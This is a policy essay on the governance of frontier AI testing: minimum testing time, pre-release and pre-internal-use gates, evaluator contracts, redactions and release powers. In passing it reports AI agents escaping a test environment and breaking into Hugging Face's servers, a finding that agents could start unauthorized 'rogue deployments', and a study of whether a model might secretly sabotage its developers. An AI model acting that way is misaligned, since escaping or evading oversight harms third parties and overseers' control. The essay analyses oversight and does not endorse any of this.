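The limit is about 9.5% for 30 runs and about 1% for the 300 runs that thirty days would give. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answers.

| Time allowed | Runs, at ten a day | Highest success rate not excluded if every run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 30 | 9.5% |
| 5 days (slightly more than Apollo had with Sonnet 4.5) | 50 | 5.8% |
| 10 days (METR with Mythos 5.1) | 100 | 3.0% |
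| 20 days (the European code's example) | 200 | 1.5% |
| 30 days | 300 | 1.0% |

The difference matters a great deal if an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 9.5%, someone who makes 50 independent attempts is 99% likely to succeed at least once. At 1%, the chance is still about 39%, so even a month of failures would not rule out serious danger from a persistent attacker.

The calculation assumes independent runs of the same model on the same task, with good elicitation and a reliable way to recognize success. It also assumes no setup time. An evaluator that loses one of its three days to a faulty account completes only 20 runs, and the limit rises to 13.9%.

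A developer in a hurry could shorten some of the testing by offering the evaluator more computing power. An evaluator that can do 100 runs a day finishes 300 in three days. But people still have to read the failed runs, work out what went wrong and try a better method, and they can't do a month of this work in three days. Trials in which volunteers attempt a task with the model's help take even longer. A rule about testing time should therefore guarantee both a minimum number of days and enough computing power to use them well.

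### The 30-day federal review

On paper, the US government can get more time than Apollo or METR had. Under the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The German broadcaster DW described this as 30 days before public release, but the public launch may come later because selected partners often get a model first.

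Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If every run failed, ten runs a day for 14 days would leave a limit of 2.1%. The 90 days in an earlier draft would have lowered it to 0.3%.

The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out that nothing in the order keeps a model off the market if the testers haven't finished. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

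Within weeks the government exercised much more control than this. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and this order made Anthropic take Fable 5 offline. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

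The administration then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On June 26 OpenAI opened the strongest version to about 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI did not think the model crossed its own risk threshold and did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI then released the model publicly and said it was working with officials on "a repeatable process".

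Later that month CNBC reported that the administration had also begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

The agencies finished their framework for the reviews by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials briefed some companies that week, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that companies still could not say how long a review would last. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for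 testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had seen it.

Think tanks on both sides of politics have argued that this arrangement amounts to required approval in practice. In June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it de facto preapproval and complained that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to pass. In August, the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that OpenAI could hardly treat a request as voluntary two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on December 4, took a similar view, describing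 a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

The claim that the review works as approval holds for the summer, when OpenAI had planned an open launch, changed it at the government's request and waited for permission to go further. The case is weaker for the autumn, because the best-documented interventions came in June and July, before the framework was finished, and the framework's secrecy makes later reviews hard to judge. Still, a developer would take a large risk by launching a very capable hacking model over the government's objection, so for such a model the review probably does work as approval, regardless of what the order says.

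This is a poor kind of approval, though. Unlike METR, the government can delay a model's release, but it has not told the public how long a delay may last or what result would end it. Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's limited preview and its reported approval, and outsiders can't tell whether officials spent that time testing the model.

According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the plan would also exempt lower-cost "open" models. These models may well be less capable, but their release is much harder to reverse. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If an open model comes anywhere near a threshold, testers need time before release even more than they would for a closed model.

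### Before release or before internal use

The federal review applies when a model leaves the company, but some of the dangers begin earlier. Staff may let a new model write code, run experiments and use internal systems months before customers see it. During that time, a model that can break into computers or speed up AI research could do harm or help build a more dangerous successor. Someone could also steal it. The danger that a novice will use a model to make a pathogen mostly begins when outsiders get access, so a review before release is usually early enough for that risk.

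OpenAI's precautions for GPT-6 Astra include a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", along with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does. The evaluation checks whether the model behaves as intended. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader rule, under which OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

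Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. A wait gives testers time that the research teams can't take from them, but it is a gate only if a bad result or an unfinished test would extend it. OpenAI's blocking review is closer to a gate in this respect. Both companies can change their own rules.

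Requiring a full outside test before any staff use a model would be unworkable, because developers produce many intermediate versions and their engineers have to use a model to find its faults and elicit its abilities. An AI developer could instead let a small team use a new model on isolated systems for testing only, just as Congress allows limited production of a weapon before its operational test. The model would have to pass an outside test before it gets wider access to the company's code, computers or research, and another before release to partners or the public.

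The first test could be shorter and focus on hacking, automated research and attempts to escape control. An outsider should take part whenever a model is clearly stronger than the last one that passed, because the public has no other way to know what a company is running privately. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have government evaluators test models before internal use and again before release.

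### Does testing cause the delay?

Developers can fairly object that every extra gate costs time. Pentagon officials had complained for years that testing made weapons late, and in 2011 the test director's office examined 67 major programs that had fallen well behind schedule or gone far enough over budget to require a report to Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2011 Annual Report* gives the results:

- In 56 programs (84%), the weapon performed badly in developmental tests, operational tests or both.
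- In eight programs (12%), trouble with conducting a test, such as an unavailable range or faulty instruments, contributed to the delay.
- In one program, a system for tracking and sending messages to Army units, the test was the only cause. The Army had deployed the unit that was supposed to take part, and the test slipped by a year.

Most programs had several causes of delay, including money and manufacturing problems, and 37 of them ran more than three years late. According to a DOT&E presentation, 47 programs did badly in developmental tests and 35 in operational ones, which means 26 did badly in both. Operational testing cost an average of about 0.65% of the total cost of acquisition in 78 recent programs.

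The test director's office had a stake in this result, but a separate team working for the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer reached much the same conclusion. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reports that the team looked at 40 delayed programs and found that problems discovered in testing had delayed 37 of them, and for much longer than the testing itself had. Only seven had delays related to testing (Military Periscope, 2011). When DOT&E (2014) extended its own study to 115 programs, it found trouble conducting tests in 26 of them (23%), nearly twice the share in its earlier study.

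These studies show that testers mostly aren't to blame when a program misses its schedule. They measured delay against the program's latest published schedule, which normally allows for the tests, so they don't show that testing takes little time. A program that set aside six months for testing and used all six would count as having no delay. The officials also chose programs that were already in trouble, so the figures don't measure how testing affects a program that goes well.

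The results carry over to AI even less directly. A month is a short delay for a weapon that takes 12 years to deliver, but a 30-day test would take up between a third and a half of the time between recent Anthropic releases. The company released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Nobody has made a comparable count of why AI models are late.

It is still useful to distinguish delays caused by slow testing from delays caused by bad results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. It did so because of what its tests had shown about the model's hacking ability, so a shorter test would have saved no time unless it had missed the problem. GPT-5.6 waited while the government worked out a process, which is much more like waiting for a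 missing test range. Anyone running a gate should record the two kinds of delay separately. A regulator can fairly be asked to reduce procedural delays, and complaints about them would then be harder to use as an excuse for ignoring bad results.

### Rules for the clock

A rule can hold a model back until a set date or until testing is complete. The June order uses a date, while the law on weapons testing requires completion. Waiting for completion protects the public better, but a slow or timid evaluator could then block a release indefinitely. A workable rule has to combine the two, guaranteeing the evaluator a minimum testing period and setting a deadline by which someone must decide whether to release the model.

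For a finished model near a threshold, 20 working days seems a reasonable minimum. The evaluator and the developer should agree on the test plan before the model is ready, so that they don't spend the first week arguing about it. Volunteer trials that need more than 20 days can start earlier on a nearly finished helpful-only version, followed by a check that the final one isn't much stronger. The other rules might look like this:

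| Event | What happens to the clock | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The developer delivers the model, the helpful-only version, the records and working accounts | It starts | The evaluator, which has three working days to name anything missing |
| Access fails, or the developer doesn't answer a request for agreed information | It stops until the developer fixes the problem | The evaluator, with appeal to the authority that assigned it |
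| The evaluator is short of staff or makes a mistake | It keeps running | No decision needed |
| The developer changes the weights, tools or computing limits | It restarts for every test that the change could affect | The evaluator, after a quick comparison of the versions |
| The evaluator finds a warning sign it can't yet explain | It runs for up to ten more working days, once | The evaluator, giving written reasons |
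| The evaluator needs still more time | It runs until a new fixed date | The authority |

Suppose a broken connection interrupts a 20-day testing period for three days, so the end date moves to day 23. On day 12 the developer delivers a new version that is better at coding. The evaluator decides that the change could affect the hacking tests but not the biology tests, so it restarts only the hacking tests, which will now finish on day 32. The developer can avoid the nine extra days by releasing the version it first delivered. The risk of delay gives the developer a good reason to finish the model before handing it over, and the evaluator doesn't have to accuse anyone of bad faith.

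The rule for what happens when time runs out matters most, because it determines who gains from delay. If testing is unfinished, the model should stay at its current stage, whether that is testing, staff use or use by a small group of partners, and the authority should have five working days to set a new date or allow a limited release. Any limited release should have the safeguards the model would need if it were over the threshold. Counting an unfinished test as a pass would reward the developer for cooperating slowly, while counting it as a failure would let a hostile or overcautious evaluator block a model by doing nothing. If the evaluator caused the delay, the authority should send more staff or bring in a second evaluator, and the developer should not have to pay for the extra time.

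An urgent security fix needs an exception, since customers may be in danger until they get it. The developer could release the fix at once and give the evaluator the changed version the same day, as long as that version adds no new abilities.

Developers would probably still announce launch dates, because customers like them. They could say that a model will come out "after testing", or give a date after the end of the longest extension the evaluator can grant itself. A company that names an earlier date should bear the embarrassment if it misses it, and the authority should not shorten the test because of the announcement.

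## Who controls what the evaluator may say

An evaluator can have the right model and plenty of time, find a dangerous ability, and still not be allowed to tell anyone outside the developer. A contract usually determines what it may say. Both sides sign it before testing starts, when neither knows how bad the results will be.

### The terms that matter

| Contract term | A finding can get out if | A finding can disappear if |
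|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The evaluator has to protect specific secrets, such as training methods | Everything it learns is secret unless the developer agrees otherwise |
| Review before publication | The developer sees a draft for a fixed period and can point out errors | The developer has to approve the text |
| Redaction | The developer can cut particular facts for stated reasons | The developer can cut anything, including the conclusion |
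| Statement of what is missing | The evaluator can always say that the developer made cuts, and whether they matter | The cuts are themselves a secret |
| Private channel | The full text also goes to the developer's board and a regulator | The full text goes only to the managers who want to release the model |

A developer's right to approve the report does the most damage, because a developer that can block a report can bargain over every sentence. A broad right to redact is less harmful if the evaluator can still state its conclusion and say that evidence is missing.

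Some confidentiality is in the evaluator's interest, since no developer will show its secrets to an organization that leaks. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of sensitivity. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. Developers still have some reason to worry. METR's *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Strict secrecy also weakens the evaluator's internal review, because colleagues who don't know which company is involved can't easily notice that a report is too kind to it.

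### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got unusually good terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers the AI agents that companies used internally from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast each company was progressing. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) adds that companies privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved, and described the design of their models and monitoring systems. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

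METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its evaluations for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

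METR acknowledged that any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined and then withdrew. If evaluators kept this option in later reports, it could badly distort the picture of the industry. Suppose ten companies take part, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave. The report would then cover eight companies, and the share with serious problems would appear to be 12.5% instead of 30%.

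The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was a subjective call and that it had not mentioned the removal of some interesting supporting details. So even if METR says that no important information is missing, other details may have been removed.

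METR held back in other ways to keep good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping such claims is ordinary editing, but the lack of comparisons is a bigger loss because an outsider can compare developers better than any of them can.

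More money would not have fixed this. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organization accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. By August, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but it still needed the companies to give it access.

The better terms didn't become standard either. By October, METR had accepted an Anthropic veto over its review of the company's work on misalignment. METR was checking one company's own risk report, which is a somewhat different job, but a veto seems no more justified there.

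### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR then looked more closely at whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

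METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate was so uncertain that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the main estimate to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so some may not have agreed with it.

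Readers can check part of this. METR published an estimate based on Anthropic's version of a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

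Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that competitors could use it to speed up. METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. That uncertainty makes the redactions a greater loss, because other experts might well read the evidence differently. If its meaning were clear, a trustworthy summary could replace most of it.

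### A true sentence that misled

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. It then added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

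According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one key indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate in a narrow sense, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic also used a doubling as the mark for judging how close its models were to its threshold for automated research, so the wording made the company look more clearly below it.

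The missing sentence protected no obvious trade secret. Knowing that Anthropic was unsure about a factor of two wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. Anthropic could have redacted the sentence from METR's review and presumably chose not to, which is to its credit. But the public didn't see it until November, and might never have seen it if an outsider hadn't read both versions.

An evaluator's contract should therefore let it comment on what the developer publishes, as well as on the model. METR used this freedom in May, when it judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

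The February report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which it only summarized. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it had not reviewed whether leaving this material out was appropriate. An evaluator should check for omissions as well as redactions because, unlike a redaction, a developer's omission of an awkward fact doesn't show readers that something is missing.

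### Dangerous secrets and valuable secrets

Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private, and they deserve different treatment. The information could help malicious actors, or it could be commercially sensitive, like details of computing and training.

If an evaluator finds that a model can design a working attack on a power grid, readers need to know that the model succeeded, how often, with how much help, and how the evaluator checked. Only a small group needs the attack itself, and its danger is a good reason to leave it out of the report. But the evaluator can nearly always publish the other facts without the method, so danger is a poor reason to withhold them.

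Commercial secrets are harder to weigh, because the developer loses money if they get out and may stop cooperating. They also seem to be the more common reason for redaction in the cases METR has described. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in a report about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly work against its users or developers. Anthropic had labeled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little harm. In an earlier review, METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance and accurately labeled. So a developer that redacts commercial information is not necessarily hiding bad news.

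Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is partly commercial and partly about safety. Faster competitors would cost it business, but anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly should also want to keep methods of speeding it up from spreading. However, this reason justifies withholding the very evidence that would show how fast Anthropic itself is moving. A company's excuse for keeping its methods secret gets better as the methods become more effective, which is also when the public most needs to know about them.

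One way to test such a reason is to ask whether the company publishes the same kind of information when it is flattering. A developer that advertises its speed to investors can't convincingly call an evaluator's estimate of that speed secret. Another is to ask whether the evaluator could publish a less detailed version. An exact list of training runs might help a rival, but a statement that experiments now take between a third and a half as long as before probably would not.

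Cotra raises a more basic objection to private evidence, arguing that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. In financial auditing, a reader can rely on a short verdict partly because accountants have agreed on what to measure. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims about it that an auditor could verify. The objection seems right for research acceleration, where even METR and Anthropic were unsure what they were looking at. It applies less to a hacking test with a clear pass or fail.

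### Who can see the full version?

A developer can keep information from the public and still share it with selected outsiders. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of the METR assessment. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and refused to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The company called this a trade-off that it was still assessing.

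In a letter the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee responsible for scrutinizing AI.

Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's stated worry is about helping other developers, and a parliamentary committee does not train frontier models. A committee can leak, and its members may not be able to interpret raw research data, so Anthropic could let a few of them read the report in a secure room, with a technical adviser and without taking copies. It could also ask the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on the safety and security of its models, to read the redacted evidence and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions.

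Better still, the contract could settle this before the evaluation by requiring the evaluator to send the full report to the developer's independent board committee and to a regulator on the same day it sends the draft to management. The developer could then object to publication, but it could not decide whether the committee and the regulator learned the result. US law protects Congress in a similar way by requiring the Pentagon's test director to send it the same report the Secretary of Defense receives. The evaluator should also be free to warn the regulator immediately about an urgent danger, without asking or telling the developer first.

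A private channel only helps if the recipient can act. A regulator might ignore the report or prefer to avoid a fight, and the public would never know. The evaluator should therefore be able to say publicly that it has sent a full version of its report, who received it and when.

### Making a redacted report useful

METR now opens reports of this kind with a redaction summary. For the November assessment, it could say whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret, but that the table or notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

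For the Opus 4.6 report, METR considered how much the company had redacted, what kind of material it was, and whether the public reason for the cuts was true. It also considered whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the company. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

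The evaluator can also list the kinds of material it removed. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the cuts were wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on that, but a false statement is much riskier when the cuts are listed, because OpenAI staff or a later investigator could contradict it.

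Private explanations need the same treatment. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR marked the places where correspondence with Anthropic had led it to drop or soften an objection. For example, it had questioned a claim that the model was more willing to help with safety research, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately explained the change. Developers naturally offer explanations that lead evaluators to drop criticism, so these marks help readers notice if an evaluator is conceding too much. But Anthropic also admitted in the correspondence that one of its experiments was flawed, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the others.

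An evaluator could go further and say how much the private evidence changed its estimate. Suppose it would put the odds that a model has crossed a threshold at 1 to 1 based on the public evidence alone, and at 3 to 1 after seeing the private evidence. If it publishes both figures, readers know that the private evidence tripled the odds. A skeptic who put the odds at 1 to 4 (20%) based on the same public evidence could then triple them to 3 to 4 (about 43%).

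This works only if the reader trusts the evaluator to weigh the evidence, and real evidence rarely produces such neat numbers. But even a rough version would be useful. In November, for example, METR could have stated the speed-up it would have estimated from the public evidence alone. Readers could then have seen whether the redacted evidence pointed to faster or slower progress than the benchmarks did.

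The redaction statement should also appear beside the main conclusion, because qualifications get lost quickly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits that the estimate was about well-specified tasks.

Finally, an evaluator should include a redaction statement in every report, even when the developer has cut nothing, so that readers can treat a missing statement as a warning. If the evaluator included one only when there were cuts to declare, a developer could forbid it and the report would still look normal.

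### Employees who talk to the evaluator

An evaluator's right to speak does little good if the developer's staff are afraid to tell it anything. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

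In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

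OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no specifics. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

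The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who hears only that colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with METR may decide to answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible, and the evaluator would probably never learn what the employee left out.

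A contract can reduce this risk. It should name the subjects that staff may discuss with the evaluator, provide a secure way to send documents, and allow interviews without a manager present. The developer should promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those limits. If the developer thinks an employee has shared something beyond those limits, it should have to explain the case to someone independent, such as the board committee, before dismissing that person. The evaluator should be able to report publicly that a source lost their job during or soon after an investigation, if the source agrees.

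## Who decides on release once the results are in

A developer may still be free to release a model after an evaluator warns that it is dangerous. The warning's effect depends on who has the power to act on it, what they have to prove, and what happens if they do nothing.

### Six powers, from weak to strong

| Power | Who has to prove what | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the developer | The evaluator has to persuade the developer | The developer can release the model |
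| Public report | The evaluator has to persuade customers, reporters and politicians | The developer can release the model |
| Duty to answer the evaluator in writing | The developer has to explain its response, but not prove that the model is safe | The developer can release the model, though it may pay a fine for silence |
| Court order sought by the government | The government has to convince a judge that the model is dangerous | The developer can release the model |
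| Official order to halt | An official has to find that the model is dangerous, and the developer can challenge the finding | The developer can release the model |
| License required before release | The developer has to show that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased |

If officials fail to act because they are slow, busy or afraid of a fight, a model is released under the first five powers but held back under a license.

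A staff shortage therefore has opposite effects under the two strongest powers, halting models and licensing them. Khan points out that the government assessments OpenAI proposes would constrain releases only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier model. An agency that can halt models will miss some dangerous ones if it loses half its testers, and no developer will complain. At a licensing agency, the same loss creates a queue, which gives the waiting developers a good reason to ask Congress for more staff. The agency might also clear the queue by approving models it has barely examined, so licensing doesn't remove the need for money and staff.

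Most outside evaluators today have only the first two powers, and their contracts often limit the second. The White House accord doesn't let its auditors hold a model back, and the federal review under the June 2026 order is officially voluntary.

### State laws leave the decision with the developer

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging on this kind of regulation, which requires companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. When both laws were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that the frameworks would have to describe how a company assesses and reduces risk and how it protects its models.

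Under SB 53, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, including the results and how much outsiders were involved. But the developer sets the threshold, judges the results and decides on release. Neither state requires anyone else to approve the model. Both laws therefore belong at the second level of the scale, and they have the added weakness that the developer writes the public report.

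The penalties are also small. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, state laws of this kind cap liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million. A fine of that size may well get a company to publish a document, which costs it little, but is unlikely to persuade it to withhold a model that could earn billions.

Other states may add to these laws. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315, and a frontier AI provision from the Massachusetts Senate is still in conference and not yet law. California's example will probably have more influence than either. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

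### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the first detailed federal bill of 2026, would add two stronger powers but still let the developer make the initial decision. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for these frameworks.

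The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization. This verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would have to report at least every six months, sending the report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The bill then sets deadlines:

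- Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
- Within seven days of that answer, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends Commerce the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

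This is a strong version of the duty to answer, because the evaluator judges the answer. A developer that misses a deadline could pay up to $1 million a day. But it could apparently meet every deadline while rejecting most of the advice, as long as it said so.

If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.

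A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, which requires a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Once the order is final, the burden shifts to the developer, because a court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral, though.

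Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill leaves companies to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model, though it credited the bill for letting the government halt one. The objection seems right, because even honest managers will tend to overestimate the benefits of their own release. The verifier checks their reasoning, but the bill doesn't require a verifier's report before any particular release. At Anthropic's recent pace, a company could release two models between one report and the next.

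The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of such rules. The Foundation for American Innovation liked the bill and considered this ban narrower than the override in an earlier draft, since states could still regulate how people use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the ban had no end date.

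Trahan's revised version, public by early December, no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. It still relies on verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally signed on to it. Dropping the override is an improvement as long as the federal bill leaves so much to the developer, because a state could still add the requirement that Congress left out.

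### A judge, a license or government testers

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the bill would require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Duflo and colleagues found similar competition among auditors in Gujarat, even though the state certified them.

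To stop a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court with a detailed case separate from anything the evaluator had said. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

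Hashim thinks the draft improves on FRONTIER in areas such as company security and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. But having to go to court before stopping a model is poorly suited to a fast-moving danger, and under the draft a judge would have to start again on a technical question that specialists had already spent weeks studying.

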